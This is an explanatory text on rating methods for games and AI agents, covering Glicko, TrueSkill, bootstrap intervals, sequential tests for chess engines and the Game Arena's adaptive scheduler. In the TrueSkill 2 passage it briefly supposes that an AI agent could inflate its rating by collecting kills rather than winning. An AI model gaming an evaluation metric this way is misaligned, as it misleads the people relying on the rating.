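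The formula for RD′ depends on the opponents and the expected scores but not on the results. A player who wins ten straight games against equal opponents therefore ends up with the same RD as one who wins five and loses five, even though the ten wins suggest that the old rating was wrong. *Dynamic paired comparison models with stochastic variances* (Glickman, 2001) makes the related criticism that models with a fixed rate of change do not allow for sudden changes in ability.

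Glicko-2 adds a third number for each player, the volatility, which replaces c. According to a summary on the Lichess forum, volatility is high for a player with erratic results and low for a consistent one. With the deviation φ and the volatility σ in units of natural log-odds, the deviation widens to √(φ² + σ²) before the new results count. A common starting volatility, 0.06, is about 10 Elo points per period.

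To update the volatility, Glicko-2 uses the period's games alone to estimate how far the player's strength is from the old rating. If the square of that gap is larger than φ² + σ² plus the variance expected from luck in the games, the volatility rises; otherwise it falls. For a player with an RD of 50 who plays ten even games, six wins would lower the volatility slightly, while seven or more would raise it. With common settings, even ten wins out of ten raise the volatility by only about 0.3%, so a player's rating starts to move noticeably faster only after many unexpected results.

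Glicko-Boost reacts more quickly. If a player's score in a month is so far above expectation that luck would produce it only 2.5% of the time, the system increases the player's RD and calculates the month again. In Glickman's hypothetical tournament, a player rated 2075 with an RD of 120 scores 5.5 out of 6 against opponents rated about 200 points higher. The boost raises the player's starting RD to 153, which makes the new rating 2330 instead of 2265.

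Glicko-Boost also runs each update twice, the second time with the opponents' new ratings, which is a small step towards a batch fit. Another player in the example falls from 2255 to 2051 in the first pass but only to 2075 in the second, because some of the opponents had been rated too low.

### Skill and performance in TrueSkill

Glicko handles games between two players. *TrueSkill*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, presents a model that also covers games with eight people playing separately or in teams.

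TrueSkill describes a player's uncertain skill with a normal distribution of mean μ and standard deviation σ. In each game, a player's performance varies around their skill with a fixed standard deviation β, and the player with the best performance wins. Xbox Live started everyone at μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, or 8.33, and set β to half the starting σ, or 4.17. A player whose skill is β points higher than an opponent's wins 76% of games, the same as a player with a 200-point lead on the Elo scale. A newcomer's σ is twice β, so it corresponds to about 400 Elo points, close to Glicko's starting RD of 350.

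Before the game, TrueSkill assigns a probability to every combination of skills and performances. After the game, it updates by ruling out all combinations in which the loser performed better. The remaining combinations give a new curve for each player's skill. This curve isn't quite normal, so TrueSkill replaces it with the normal curve that has the same mean and standard deviation, or with a close approximation to that normal curve in games with more players.

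For two players, with draws impossible, let

c² = 2β² + σ₁² + σ₂² and t = (μ₁ − μ₂)/c,

where player 1 is the winner. Here c is the standard deviation of the difference between the two performances, and t measures how strongly player 1 was expected to win. Two correction factors depend on t:

v = N(t)/Φ(t) and w = v(v + t),

where N is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of t. The new values are

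μ₁′ = μ₁ + (σ₁²/c)v, μ₂′ = μ₂ − (σ₂²/c)v, and σᵢ′² = σᵢ²(1 − (σᵢ²/c²)w).

The factor v is large after an upset and small after an expected win. It is 2.37 when t is −2 and 0.06 when t is 2.

Suppose two newcomers play each other. Both variances are 69.4 and β² is 17.4, so c² is 173.6 and c is 13.18. The means are equal, so t is 0, v is 0.798 and w is 0.637. The winner's mean rises by 69.4/13.18 × 0.798 = 4.2, to 29.2, and the loser's falls to 20.8. Both variances shrink by about a quarter to 51.8, so each player's new σ is 7.19.

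If those means were exact, the winner would have a 92% chance of winning a rematch. With the uncertainty included, TrueSkill gives 76%. The model's assumptions imply about 80%, because the first game showed that one player was probably better than the other but not whether both were strong or both weak. TrueSkill loses this link between the two players because it stores a separate curve for each, which lets it update only the players in the game.

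### Rankings, draws and teams

A game with several players works the same way, except that the result fixes the order of all the performances. If three newcomers finish first, second and third, their means become about 31.3, 25.0 and 18.7. Their σ falls to about 6.7 for the first and last players and about 6.2 for the middle one. Finishing second leaves the middle player's mean unchanged but makes both very high and very low skill less likely.

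TrueSkill models draws with one more parameter, a margin ε. A game is a draw if the two performances differ by less than ε. Herbrich and colleagues choose ε to match how often draws occur in the game. In the Xbox settings for two players, ε is 0.74 at a draw rate of 10%. A draw between two newcomers then leaves both means at 25 but reduces each σ to 6.46, compared with 7.17 after a win. The draw reduces σ more because it shows that the two performances were very close, whereas a win only shows which was higher.

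For teams, the model adds up the members' performances and compares the totals. If two newcomers beat two others, each winner's mean rises to 28.0, less than the 29.2 after an individual win, because each player accounts for only part of the result. Each player's mean moves in proportion to their variance, so if a newcomer wins alongside a veteran whose σ is 1, the newcomer's mean rises about 69 times as much as the veteran's.

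Treating a team's performance as the sum of its players' performances implies that a strong player can make up for a weak one point for point, and that players contribute the same amount whoever is on their team. This is a demanding assumption. It does not fit games in which the weakest member can lose the match for everyone, or games in which teams do better when their members have practised together.

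Teams of unequal size cause another problem. Two players with a skill of 25 have the same total as one player with a skill of 50, so the forecast depends on where the scale's zero point is, which makes no difference when two individuals play. The Game Arena's version of Werewolf has two werewolves against six other players. If all eight had equal skill, a plain sum would predict that the werewolves lose practically every game. For Werewolf, *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates each model's skill separately for each role.

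Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo on thousands of games from the test release of the Xbox game *Halo 2*. They measured how often each system predicted the wrong order before a game. They also tested each system on the 20% of games that the other system predicted would be closest.

| | Elo errors, all games | TrueSkill errors, all games | Elo errors on TrueSkill's picks | TrueSkill errors on Elo's picks |
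|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight individuals | 32.1% | 30.8% | 38.3% | 35.6% |
| Four against four | 34.9% | 35.2% | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| One against one | 33.2% | 32.4% | 40.6% | 30.8% |
| Eight against eight | 39.5% | 38.2% | 44.1% | 29.9% |

Across all games the difference was small, and with teams of four Elo was slightly better. Herbrich and colleagues suggest that the problem may be TrueSkill's adding up of the players' performances, since most of those games were Capture the Flag, where teammates have to work together to steal the other team's flag. When each system was tested on the games that the other had picked as close, TrueSkill did much better. In two of the four modes, it made fewer errors on Elo's picks than on all games, which means that many of those picks were not close. This is probably because Elo gives new players the same starting rating, which makes their games look even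 until their ratings separate.

In the comparison, Elo used a constant K of 24 and an improvised rule for teams that averaged a player's updates against everyone else in the game. The results therefore support tracking uncertainty and modelling groups of players, but they do not show that TrueSkill is better than Glicko in two-player games.

Microsoft published an extended version, TrueSkill 2, in 2018. It also uses individual statistics such as kills and deaths, and it accounts for players who quit early or join as a group. On *Halo 5* matches it predicted 68% of results correctly, compared with 52% for the original. But a rating that rewards kills as well as wins no longer measures only the ability to win, and an AI agent could learn to raise its rating by collecting kills.

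### The conservative score

Xbox Live displayed only the value μ − 3σ for each player. A newcomer starts at 25 − 25 = 0. After the first game between two newcomers, the winner's displayed score is 7.6 and the loser's is −0.8. Herbrich and colleagues describe μ − 3σ as the level that the player's skill exceeds with 99% probability. For a normal curve the probability is closer to 99.9%, so the score is a more conservative estimate than they intended.

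Ranking by the conservative score keeps lucky newcomers off the top of the leaderboard, but the resulting order is not the most likely order of skill. Suppose agent A has μ = 32 and σ = 3, while agent B has μ = 29 and σ = 1. Their conservative scores are 23 and 26, so B ranks first, although there is about an 83% chance that A is the stronger agent. If both continue to play at the same level, A will overtake B simply because its σ shrinks.

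This policy is reasonable for a console with millions of players because it gives them a reason to keep playing. On a leaderboard of language models, it would hold down the rank of every new release until the evaluators had paid for enough games. Showing μ with an interval around it avoids this problem and lets readers decide how cautious to be.

### Frozen agents

Glicko and TrueSkill both assume that skill changes between games. The Xbox version of TrueSkill adds a small variance of (σ₀/100)² before each game, where σ₀ is the starting σ. *Allowing the skills to vary*, a textbook treatment of the model, similarly treats a player's skill in the next game as their skill in the last one plus a small random change centred on zero.

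A frozen agent's skill does not change in this way, so adding uncertainty effectively discards old results. Suppose a frozen agent plays ten even games per rating period against opponents whose ratings are exact. If its RD starts at 350 and never grows between periods, it falls to 11 points after 1,000 games. With Glicko's growth constant at 34.6, the RD levels off at about 57 points, however long the agent plays. Without growth, it would reach that level after about 37 games. TrueSkill adds less uncertainty on Xbox, but in even games this still stops σ from falling below about 0.8, or 38 points on the Elo scale.

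Setting the growth to zero removes this limit. As with Elo, a batch Bradley–Terry fit suits frozen agents better still, and it keeps the links between ratings that TrueSkill drops. Sites for human players still track changing skill. Plomecka and colleagues cite Lichess, which uses Glicko-2, and the board-game site Yucata, which uses TrueSkill.

Outside evaluators can find it hard to check whether an agent is really frozen. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues accessed their models through the providers' public interfaces, with the default text-generation settings. If a provider changed those defaults during a tournament, the agent's name would stay the same and the evaluators might never know.

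### Training runs

Rating each checkpoint of a training run as a separate agent avoids averaging over a changing network, but every checkpoint then needs enough games of its own.

OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, was a prominent early case. OpenAI trained it for about ten months, mostly through games against itself, before it beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. Results from such games cannot show progress, because an agent that plays an exact copy of itself scores 50% on average however good it becomes. OpenAI instead had the current version play against a pool of frozen reference agents and used TrueSkill to plot its skill over the course of training. The ratings of the reference agents provided a fixed scale for measuring its improvement.

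Neighbouring checkpoints usually have similar strength, and whole-history rating, which Rémi Coulom published in 2008, makes use of this. It gives a player a separate Bradley–Terry rating for each time at which the player competed, and then finds the whole series of ratings that maximises

log-likelihood of all games − Σₜ (rₜ₊₁ − rₜ)² / (2w²Δt),

where w sets how much skill typically changes per unit of time and Δt is the time between two ratings. The second term penalises sudden jumps.

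Suppose a learning agent plays ten games against a frozen opponent and wins five, then trains for a week and wins eight out of ten. With the opponent's rating fixed at zero, separate fits rate the two versions at 0 and 241 points, while a single fit to all 20 games gives both versions 108. If a typical change in a week is 100 points, whole-history rating gives 77 for the first version and 140 for the second. Ten games are weak evidence, so the method pulls the two ratings towards each other but still lets them differ.

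Glicko and the original TrueSkill only carry information forwards, so a result in June cannot correct a rating from May. Graepel's *TrueSkill Skill Rating System* mentions a later generalisation, TrueSkill Through Time, which tracks skill over a player's whole history and can revise earlier estimates, so later wins can also raise the rating of an earlier version.

Looking backwards makes sense for a training run because all the games are available when the researchers draw the curve. The penalty on jumps suits training less well. It treats gains and losses as equally likely, although training is supposed to produce gains, and it smooths over a sudden collapse or breakthrough that the researchers may particularly want to find. TrueSkill 2 does assume that players tend to improve, especially in their first matches. When a jump matters, playing more games with the checkpoints on either side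 of it is safer than relying on the smoothed curve.

### Agents that remember earlier games

An agent's play can change while its weights stay fixed, if it can see what happened in earlier games. The Game Arena's poker tournament encourages such changes. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues divide each pairing into independent episodes of 100 hands. Within an episode, each model receives a text record of all previous hands, and both players' private cards are revealed after every hand, even when the rules of poker would keep them hidden. The models are instructed to start from a theoretically sound strategy and to depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits.

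A model's skill may therefore change between the first and hundredth hands of an episode. The next episode starts with an empty record, so the model's skill returns to its starting level. The stable-skill assumption can still hold for whole episodes even if it fails for individual hands.

This affects which results can be treated as separate evidence. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues estimate uncertainty by resampling whole episodes, because hands within an episode are related. A model that misreads its opponent early may keep losing chips through the same mistake for the next 80 hands. Plomecka and colleagues likewise enter each 100-hand episode into the unified leaderboard as a single win, loss or draw.

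The rating then depends on the length of the episode. Suppose a model wins 45% of its first 50 hands against an opponent and 60% of the next 50, once it has learned the opponent's habits. It would average 52.5% in episodes of 100 hands but only 45% in episodes of 50, so its strength is defined only for a given episode length. An agent that kept its notes from one episode to the next would be harder to rate, because even whole episodes would no longer be repetitions of the same test. A method that tracks changing skill would then be appropriate again.

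### Harness changes

A language model's rating can also jump because somebody rewrites its harness, the software around it. In September 2026, the Game Arena moved eight models to an updated harness. Plomecka and colleagues report these models' ratings on the unified leaderboard before and after the move. The pool also grew from 23 models to 39 between the two sets of ratings.

| | Before | After | Change |
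|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.6 | 146.9 | +101.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 94.9 | +94.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.9 | 178.2 | +81.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 100.3 | +76.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 144.2 | 201.4 | +57.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.8 | 122.4 | +53.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 161.0 | 201.4 | +40.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 60.3 | 80.9 | +20.6 |

A gain of 101 points means Claude Opus 4.6 with the new harness should score about 64% against Claude Opus 4.6 with the old one. Part of the changes probably comes from the arrival of new opponents. We can estimate how large that part could be from the 15 models whose harness stayed the same, whose ratings moved by between −27 and +19 points around their fixed average. Grok 4.3's gain is barely outside that range, but most of the others are far beyond it.

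The old rating's margin of error did not account for such a jump. Before the update, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 36 to 56 points. That interval described how much the rating might have differed if the same agents had played other games, but the new harness made Claude Opus 4.6 a different agent.

After a harness update, a system such as Glicko-2 could in principle detect the change in skill from surprising results and adjust the rating over time. Human players have to be rated this way because their improvement has no recorded date. Since the logs record when a harness was updated, evaluators can start a new record for the updated version. The Game Arena did this for eight models and left the old versions' games out of the current ratings. Rating the models again took 34,725 games, almost a quarter of all the games used for the November leaderboard.

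Among the 15 unchanged models, only two of the 105 pairs changed order between the two leaderboards. With the eight updated models included, 34 of the 253 pairs changed order. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 23 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 to 25 points behind, although both had moved to the new harness.

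## How many games a rating needs

If two equally strong agents play 40 games against each other without draws, their results will put them more than 50 Elo points apart about 43% of the time. More games reduce such errors, but they cost money. One 100-hand poker match between language models in the Game Arena costs about $35, based on figures from Plomecka and colleagues, so evaluators need to know how much each extra game reduces the error.

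### The precision of a rating difference

If A beats B with probability p, A's share of wins over n games varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). Turning that share into log-odds magnifies the error, because log-odds rise at the rate 1/(p(1−p)) as p rises. Multiplying the two gives a standard error of 1/√(np(1−p)) in log-odds. One unit of log-odds is 173.7 Elo points, so

standard error = 173.7 / √(np(1−p)) points.

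For evenly matched agents, p(1−p) is 1/4, so the standard error is 347/√n. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

| Direct games | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 points | ±215 |
| 40 | 55 points | ±108 |
| 100 | 35 points | ±68 |
| 400 | 17 points | ±34 |
| 1,200 | 10 points | ±20 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 points | ±7 |

Halving the standard error of a rating takes four times as many games. Draws reduce the error, because a half point is close to the expected score in an even match. If a share d of the games in such a match are draws, the standard error is multiplied by √(1−d). For 40 games, it is 55 rating points with no draws and 39 with 20 draws.

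### Lopsided games and shared opponents

As in Glicko's update, games between unequal agents provide little information about the exact rating gap. With 40 games, the standard error of the estimated gap is 96 points if the true gap is 400 and 277 points if it is 800. At 800 points, the weaker agent has about a two-in-three chance of losing all 40 games, in which case the results alone set no upper limit on the gap.

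But it takes few games to tell which of two unevenly matched agents is better. A true lead of 20 points takes about 820 games to equal 1.645 standard errors, the usual threshold for 95% confidence in the lead's direction. A 100-point lead takes about 35 games, and a 400-point lead about six, though the approximation is rough for a lead that large. Rowland and colleagues prove a similar result for a procedure that keeps sampling each comparison until the confidence intervals separate. The number of games it needs grows roughly as one over the square of the smallest gap. If two agents are exactly equal, no procedure of this kind is guaranteed to stop, so a practical one needs a cap on the number of games.

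Games against other opponents also help to compare A with B. If A and B each play 40 games against C, and all three are about equally strong, we can estimate A's lead over B by subtracting B's lead over C from A's lead over C. The combined standard error is 78 points, the same as from 20 direct games. In a pool of ten equal agents where every pair plays 40 games, A and B have their own 40 games plus the equivalent of 20 from each of the eight shared opponents. The total is equivalent to 200 direct games, which reduces the standard error from 55 points to 25.

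This gain depends on additivity. Suppose A's style works unusually well against C, so that A scores against C as if it were 60 points stronger than it is against B. An estimate of A's lead over B that relies only on games against C will then be 60 points too high. More games will shrink its standard error but not this bias, because the standard error measures only the luck in the results.

### Bootstrap intervals

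The formula is hard to apply when agents play many opponents of different strengths and the fit weights some games more than others. The bootstrap replaces it with repeated sampling. A computer randomly draws a new set of games from the recorded ones, of the same size and with replacement, so some games appear more than once and others not at all. It refits the ratings to the new set and repeats the process several hundred times. An agent's 95% interval spans the middle 95% of its refitted ratings.

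For the Game Arena's unified leaderboard, Plomecka and colleagues draw 500 such sets, with the number of games fixed for each pairing and seat order. The 95% intervals are 13.8 points wide on average. Of all 741 pairs of models, 691 are clearly separated, but only 11 of the 38 pairs of neighbours in the ranking are. A model can have a precise rating and still have an uncertain rank if several others are within a few points of it.

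To test whether two models differ, it is better to compute an interval for the difference between their ratings, from the same bootstrap samples, than to check whether their separate intervals overlap. The overlap test is too strict because the two ratings are unlikely to have large errors in opposite directions at once. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol's interval starts at 271.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash's ends at 272.8, so they overlap. But if the errors are independent, the difference of 12.3 points has a margin of error of about 9.6, so its interval excludes zero.

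The bootstrap must also resample the right unit. Hands within a poker episode are related, as the previous section explained, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues resample whole episodes. The Game Arena's two team games pose a similar problem. One model controls both players on a side, so software that compares every player with every opponent records each result four times. Resampling those records separately treats one result as four pieces of evidence. This narrows the average interval on the unified leaderboard from 13.8 points to 12.7, even though it affects only two of the ten games.

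Splitting up related games can also make an interval too wide. When two models play the same deal from both sides, each gets the good cards once, so the luck partly cancels. A bootstrap that draws the two games separately doesn't account for this. Drawing them as a pair narrows the intervals by about 12% in Bargaining, a negotiation game, and 10% in poker.

Whatever unit is resampled, the bootstrap can only draw from results that happened. If A won all eight of its games against B, A wins every game against B in every sample, and the estimated uncertainty for that pairing is zero. Yet an agent with a true 90% chance of winning each game would win eight in a row 43% of the time.

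### Mirrored games and duplicate poker

Evaluators can also reduce the luck in each result instead of adding games. They can replay the same random starting conditions with colours or seats swapped, so that a lucky start favours each model once. The Game Arena does this to balance the first-move advantage.

Poker ratings need many games because a bad player with good cards often beats a good player with bad ones. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use duplicate poker, a standard format in computer poker tournaments. They shuffle the decks for each 100-hand episode in advance, and two models play the episode twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. Each pair of models plays 10,000 deals twice, for a total of 20,000 hands. With ten models, each model plays 180,000 hands, compared with about 3,800 per model in PokerBattle, an earlier online contest between language models.

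Duplicate play does not remove all luck. The two models bet differently, so the same cards lead to different situations, and each model's information about its opponent depends on the play so far. After 180,000 hands each, Claude Opus 4.5 had won 17.6 big blinds per 100 hands and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had won 12.8 (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets), but their bootstrap distributions still overlapped.

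A rating's precision also depends on how the leaderboard scores the hands. The unified leaderboard counts each episode as one result, so 20,000 hands become 200 results. By the formula above, 200 independent results between equally strong players give a standard error of 25 points. Mirroring narrows the intervals by 10%, which corresponds to about 19% less variance, so a mirrored poker match needs about a fifth fewer episodes for the same precision.

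### Sequential tests for chess engines

Developers of chess engines have to detect much smaller differences than these. A typical improvement to Stockfish is worth a point or two, and Stockfish's FAQ states that measuring such small differences accurately usually takes tens of thousands of games. Since most proposed changes turn out to be useless, developers want to stop testing the bad ones early.

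Testers cannot keep checking the results and stop when the 95% interval for the rating difference excludes zero, because chance would eventually produce such an interval even for two identical programs. The sequential probability ratio test avoids this problem by comparing two hypotheses fixed in advance, for instance that the new version is 0 or 10 points stronger than the old one.

Without draws, these hypotheses give the new version a 50% or 51.4% chance of winning each game. A win is slightly more probable under the second hypothesis, so it adds ln(0.514/0.5), or about 0.028, to a running total called the log-likelihood ratio. Each loss subtracts about 0.029. The developers accept the change if the total reaches 2.94 and reject it at −2.94. These limits are ±ln(0.95/0.05), which keeps the chance of each kind of error near 5%. After 2,000 games, the change passes only if the new version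 has won about 131 more games than it has lost.

Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the pairs of hypotheses in common use.

| Test | Lower hypothesis | Upper hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, improvement, short games | 0 | 2 |
| Stockfish, improvement, long games | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Stockfish, removal of code | −1.75 | 0.25 |
| Other top-30 engines, improvement | 0 | 3 |
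| Engines outside the top 200, improvement | 0 | 10 |

A change to Stockfish has to pass both the short and the long test, so a worthless one should get through at most about once in 400 attempts. The short games start with 10 seconds per player and the long ones with 60, plus a small increment for each move. A contributor to the forum thread *Usage sprt / cutechess-cli* points out that a change whose true value lies halfway between the two hypotheses has an even chance of passing a single test. Many real but tiny gains therefore fail too.

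*Fishtest Mathematics*, which documents Stockfish's testing system, explains that the Stockfish bounds are in "normalized Elo". This unit accounts for how much the results vary, so the expected length of a test does not depend on the draw rate or the choice of openings.

Stockfish's *Creating my first test* gives the results for a change that removed a multiplier from the engine's evaluation of positions. The change passed the short test after 38,008 games, with 10,234 wins, 10,021 losses and 17,753 draws, and the long test after 91,232 games. On the ordinary Elo scale, the scores correspond to gains of about 2 points and 0.5 points. The results only had to fit the upper hypothesis of 0.25 much better than the lower one of −1.75, so the developers did not need to establish that the change was a gain.

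Fishtest plays these games in pairs from the same opening, with colours swapped, and analyses the total score of each pair. Strong engines draw too often from balanced positions, so testers choose openings that favour one side. Both engines then tend to do well with the better side, and the advantage cancels within the pair. In the short test, the published counts show that pair scores had less than half the variance they would have had if the games were independent. An analysis that ignored the pairing would have needed about 2.2 times as many games for the same precision.

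A sequential test is better for making a decision than for measuring a gap. Another guide for engine programmers, also titled *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, describes a change that passed after 4,186 games with an estimated gain of 13.9 points, give or take 7.6. It warns readers not to rely on that estimate. Tests that end in a pass tend to end during a lucky run, which makes the gain look larger than it is.

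### The Game Arena's adaptive scheduler

A leaderboard has hundreds of pairs to compare instead of one. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues gave every pair the same number of games and called this a limitation, because lopsided matchups used up games that were needed for close ones. In November 2026, Plomecka and colleagues described a scheduler that addresses this.

It works on each of the ten games separately and updates its plan about every four minutes. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to all finished games, with the penalty on large ratings described earlier. For each pair that has played each other, it divides the fitted lead by its standard error and converts the ratio into a confidence, q, that the leader is the stronger model. The standard error comes from the whole fit, so results against shared opponents affect it. For example, a lead of 100 points with a standard error of 43 gives q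 = 0.99. A pair that has not met yet gets q = 0.5, regardless of any indirect evidence.

Each pair starts with a target of T games in each seat order, where T is 20 for most games, 40 for Four in a Row and Bargaining, and 100 for poker. The target stays at T until q exceeds 0.95. Above that, it becomes

T × (1 − x³), rounded down, where x = (q − 0.95)/0.05.

| Confidence q | Target when T = 100 |
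|---|---|
| 0.95 or less | 100 |
| 0.97 | 93 |
| 0.98 | 78 |
| 0.99 | 48 |
| 1.00 | 0 |

With T = 20 and q = 0.99, the target is 9 games in each order, and a pair that has played that many gets no more. If later results elsewhere in the pool reduce the confidence, the target rises and the pair can resume playing.

The platform played 147,015 episodes under this rule, 61.7% fewer than the 384,200 it would have played if every pair that met had played to its cap. At the providers' prices, the episodes cost $1.44 million instead of $3.81 million. Pairs within 40 points of each other used 96% of their caps, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 16%.

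The figure overstates the saving in the two team games, as Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge. The scheduler counted each team episode as four records, which roughly halved the standard error it calculated. A lead of one standard error (confidence 0.84) then looked like a lead of two (confidence 0.98), so the scheduler stopped the pair too early. The saving in the other eight games, 61.9%, is unaffected. If all the team-game pairs had played to their caps, the saving across the ten games would have been 53.3%.

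All these percentages also depend on the caps, which the researchers chose for practical reasons rather than deriving them from a required precision. Higher caps would have made the same schedule look more efficient.

### Testing the scheduler

Plomecka and colleagues first used simulated tournaments with known skills to test whether the scheduler could save games and keep the ranking accurate. With 30 artificial models, it used 4,969 games instead of the full tournament's 17,400. They measured accuracy with Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The correlation was 0.947 for the scheduler, 0.963 for the full tournament and 0.933 for a tournament that spread the smaller number of games evenly.

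But the simulated results come from a Bradley–Terry model, the same kind of model that the scheduler fits, so additivity holds by construction and evidence from shared opponents is always sound. The simulations can show that the scheduler handles luck well, but not what happens when an AI model does unexpectedly well against one particular opponent.

A replay of real chess games avoids this problem. The games come from an earlier tournament in which 18 language models played 40 games per pair, 6,120 in all. Whenever the scheduler chose a pair, it received that pair's next recorded games. The replay was repeated with 200 random orderings of each pair's games.

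| | Adaptive scheduler | Even allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Games used, of 6,120 | 1,462 | 1,462 |
| Rank correlation with the full tournament | 0.978 | 0.9585 |
| Pairs in the same order as in the full tournament | 98.9% | 97.9% |
| Same top five as in the full tournament | 100% of runs | 54.5% of runs |
| Typical rating error | 36.2 points | 34.1 points |

Allocating games evenly took about 2.5 times as many games as the scheduler to reach the same rank correlation, but it gave ratings slightly closer to those of the full tournament. This makes sense because the scheduler stops playing lopsided pairs once their order is clear, which leaves the size of the gap uncertain. Uneven allocation can also bias a rating that combines several games.

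The scheduler did not settle first place either, ranking the full tournament's runner-up first in 77.5% of runs. The full tournament's 6,120 games separated the top two models by 6.7 points, with a 95% interval from −62 to +67, which leaves their order too uncertain for any schedule to recover reliably.

The replay is the better evidence for the scheduler, but it covers one game and a fairly small pool. The games the scheduler used are also part of the full tournament, so both methods agree with that tournament more closely than they would with a new one.

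### Active evaluation

In *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (January 2026), Lanctot, Larson and colleagues study how to choose what to play next. An algorithm repeatedly chooses a task and two agents, receives a noisy score for each agent and updates its ranking. They average the ranking error over the entire run, so an algorithm does better if it gets the order right early rather than only at the end.

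They tested the algorithms on artificial data and on scores simulated from the published averages and standard deviations of eight agents on 57 Atari video games. Each agent plays alone, and the higher score counts as a win. The table shows the average error over 10,000 rounds for identifying and ordering the top three agents, where 0 is perfect.

| Method | Artificial data, similar tasks | Atari |
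|---|---|---|
| Plain average of scores | 0.003 | 0.242 |
| Elo, fitted to all results | 0.009 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.241 |

Soft Condorcet Optimization searches for ratings whose order contradicts the fewest recorded comparisons. Nash averaging weights tasks by the equilibrium of a game between agents and tasks. Its Atari figure is for a version that updates after every result. Plain averaging was the best method on one dataset and the worst on the other, while Elo did reasonably well on both.

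The Atari test may have favored Soft Condorcet Optimization. Atari has no known true ranking, so the researchers instead used the ranking that disagreed least with the rankings in the individual games, which is close to what Soft Condorcet Optimization itself tries to find.

Lanctot and colleagues mostly compare ways of turning results into a ranking, whereas the Game Arena replay keeps the rating model the same and changes the schedule. Most of the algorithms they tested, including Elo, chose agents and tasks at random. The few adaptive ones had mixed results. One that concentrated on a small, representative set of tasks had the lowest error on artificial data with widely varying tasks, at 0.037 compared with 0.050 for Elo. Another, which used average scores to decide which agents to test next, matched plain averaging on artificial data with similar tasks and did as badly as plain averaging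 on Atari, with an error of 0.242.

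## What a rating depends on besides skill

Playing more games reduces the effect of luck on a rating, but the rating still depends on the opponents, the game and the scale's zero point. A rating of 1600 therefore means little unless the reader knows which pool of players it comes from and which anchor fixes its scale.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a chess network that chooses its moves without searching ahead. On Lichess, its rating was 2895 when it played only humans and 2299 when it played only bots. If both ratings were on one scale, a gap of 596 points would make the higher-rated player a 31-to-1 favourite.

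Lichess nominally rates humans and bots on a single scale, but only games between the two groups can keep their ratings aligned, and such games can be rare. Lichess policy allowed the bots in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which play moves read off from successive layers of a chess network, to play only other bots. The weakest of them met the same few opponents repeatedly, so their ratings depend on how those few happened to play. The difference between the human and bot ratings of Ruoss and colleagues' network may arise because the two scales drifted apart or because its style works better against people, and the two ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

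Ruoss and colleagues also ran their own tournament between eleven agents, with 400 games per pair. They set the scale so that their largest network had the same rating in the tournament as it had against Lichess bots.

| | Tournament | Lichess, against bots |
|---|---|---|
| Largest network, no search | 2299 | 2299 |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network only | 2292 | 2224 |
| Leela Chess Zero, with search | 2858 | 2620 |
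| Stockfish, time divided among legal moves | 2711 | 2713 |
| Stockfish, same time on the whole position | 2935 | 2940 |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that learned by playing against itself. With search, it is rated 147 points above the weaker Stockfish in the tournament but 93 points below it on Lichess. The tournament ratings have margins of error of about 20 points, so luck in those games is unlikely to explain the reversal. A shared anchor lines up the two scales at only one point, so the rating gaps between the other agents can still change when the opponents change.

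### The weakest agent or a frozen group

The simplest way to anchor ratings is to give the weakest agent a zero. In the February 2026 chess ratings of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, that agent was DeepSeek V3.2, and OpenAI's o3 had 1009 points. In the November ratings, the weakest agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had 189 points in February, and o3 had 931. The drop isn't evidence that o3 got worse at chess, because the zero point had changed. The choice of zero doesn't affect o3's lead over GPT-5.2, which grew from 76 points to 100.

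The weakest agent tends to have one of the least precise ratings, because most of its games are lopsided. In the November chess ratings, Sonnet 4.5's 95% interval was 188 points wide, compared with 79 for the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon. In February, DeepSeek's interval had no width because DeepSeek defined the scale. Its uncertainty went into the other models' intervals instead.

The unified leaderboard avoids this by keeping the average of 15 unchanged models at 165.49, their average in the first release. If the November table instead set its weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, to zero, Gemini 4 Carbon would have 346 points rather than 424, but its lead over every other model would be the same.

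Because the average rating of the 15 anchor models is frozen, the arrival of one very weak model no longer raises every other rating. But new models still have to be connected to the anchors through games. Three anchors stopped playing in early October, and some later models, including Gemini 4 Carbon, never played them. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had warned that turnover could fragment the record of games. The remaining 12 anchors are still plenty, but if they all stop playing, later models will be connected to them only through chains of intermediate opponents, and each link adds error.

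### Engines and human players

An outside opponent of known strength can connect a pool's ratings to a more familiar scale. For chess, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had language models play Stockfish at several skill levels. They then estimated the models' ratings by interpolating from those levels' reference ratings on the scale of the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), which rank chess engines.

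Suppose a model scores 70% against a level rated 1400 and 40% against one rated 1700. The first result suggests a rating of 1547 and the second 1630. A straight line between the two results puts an even match at a level rated about 1603. The two levels are rated 300 points apart, but the model's scores against them imply a gap of only about 218.

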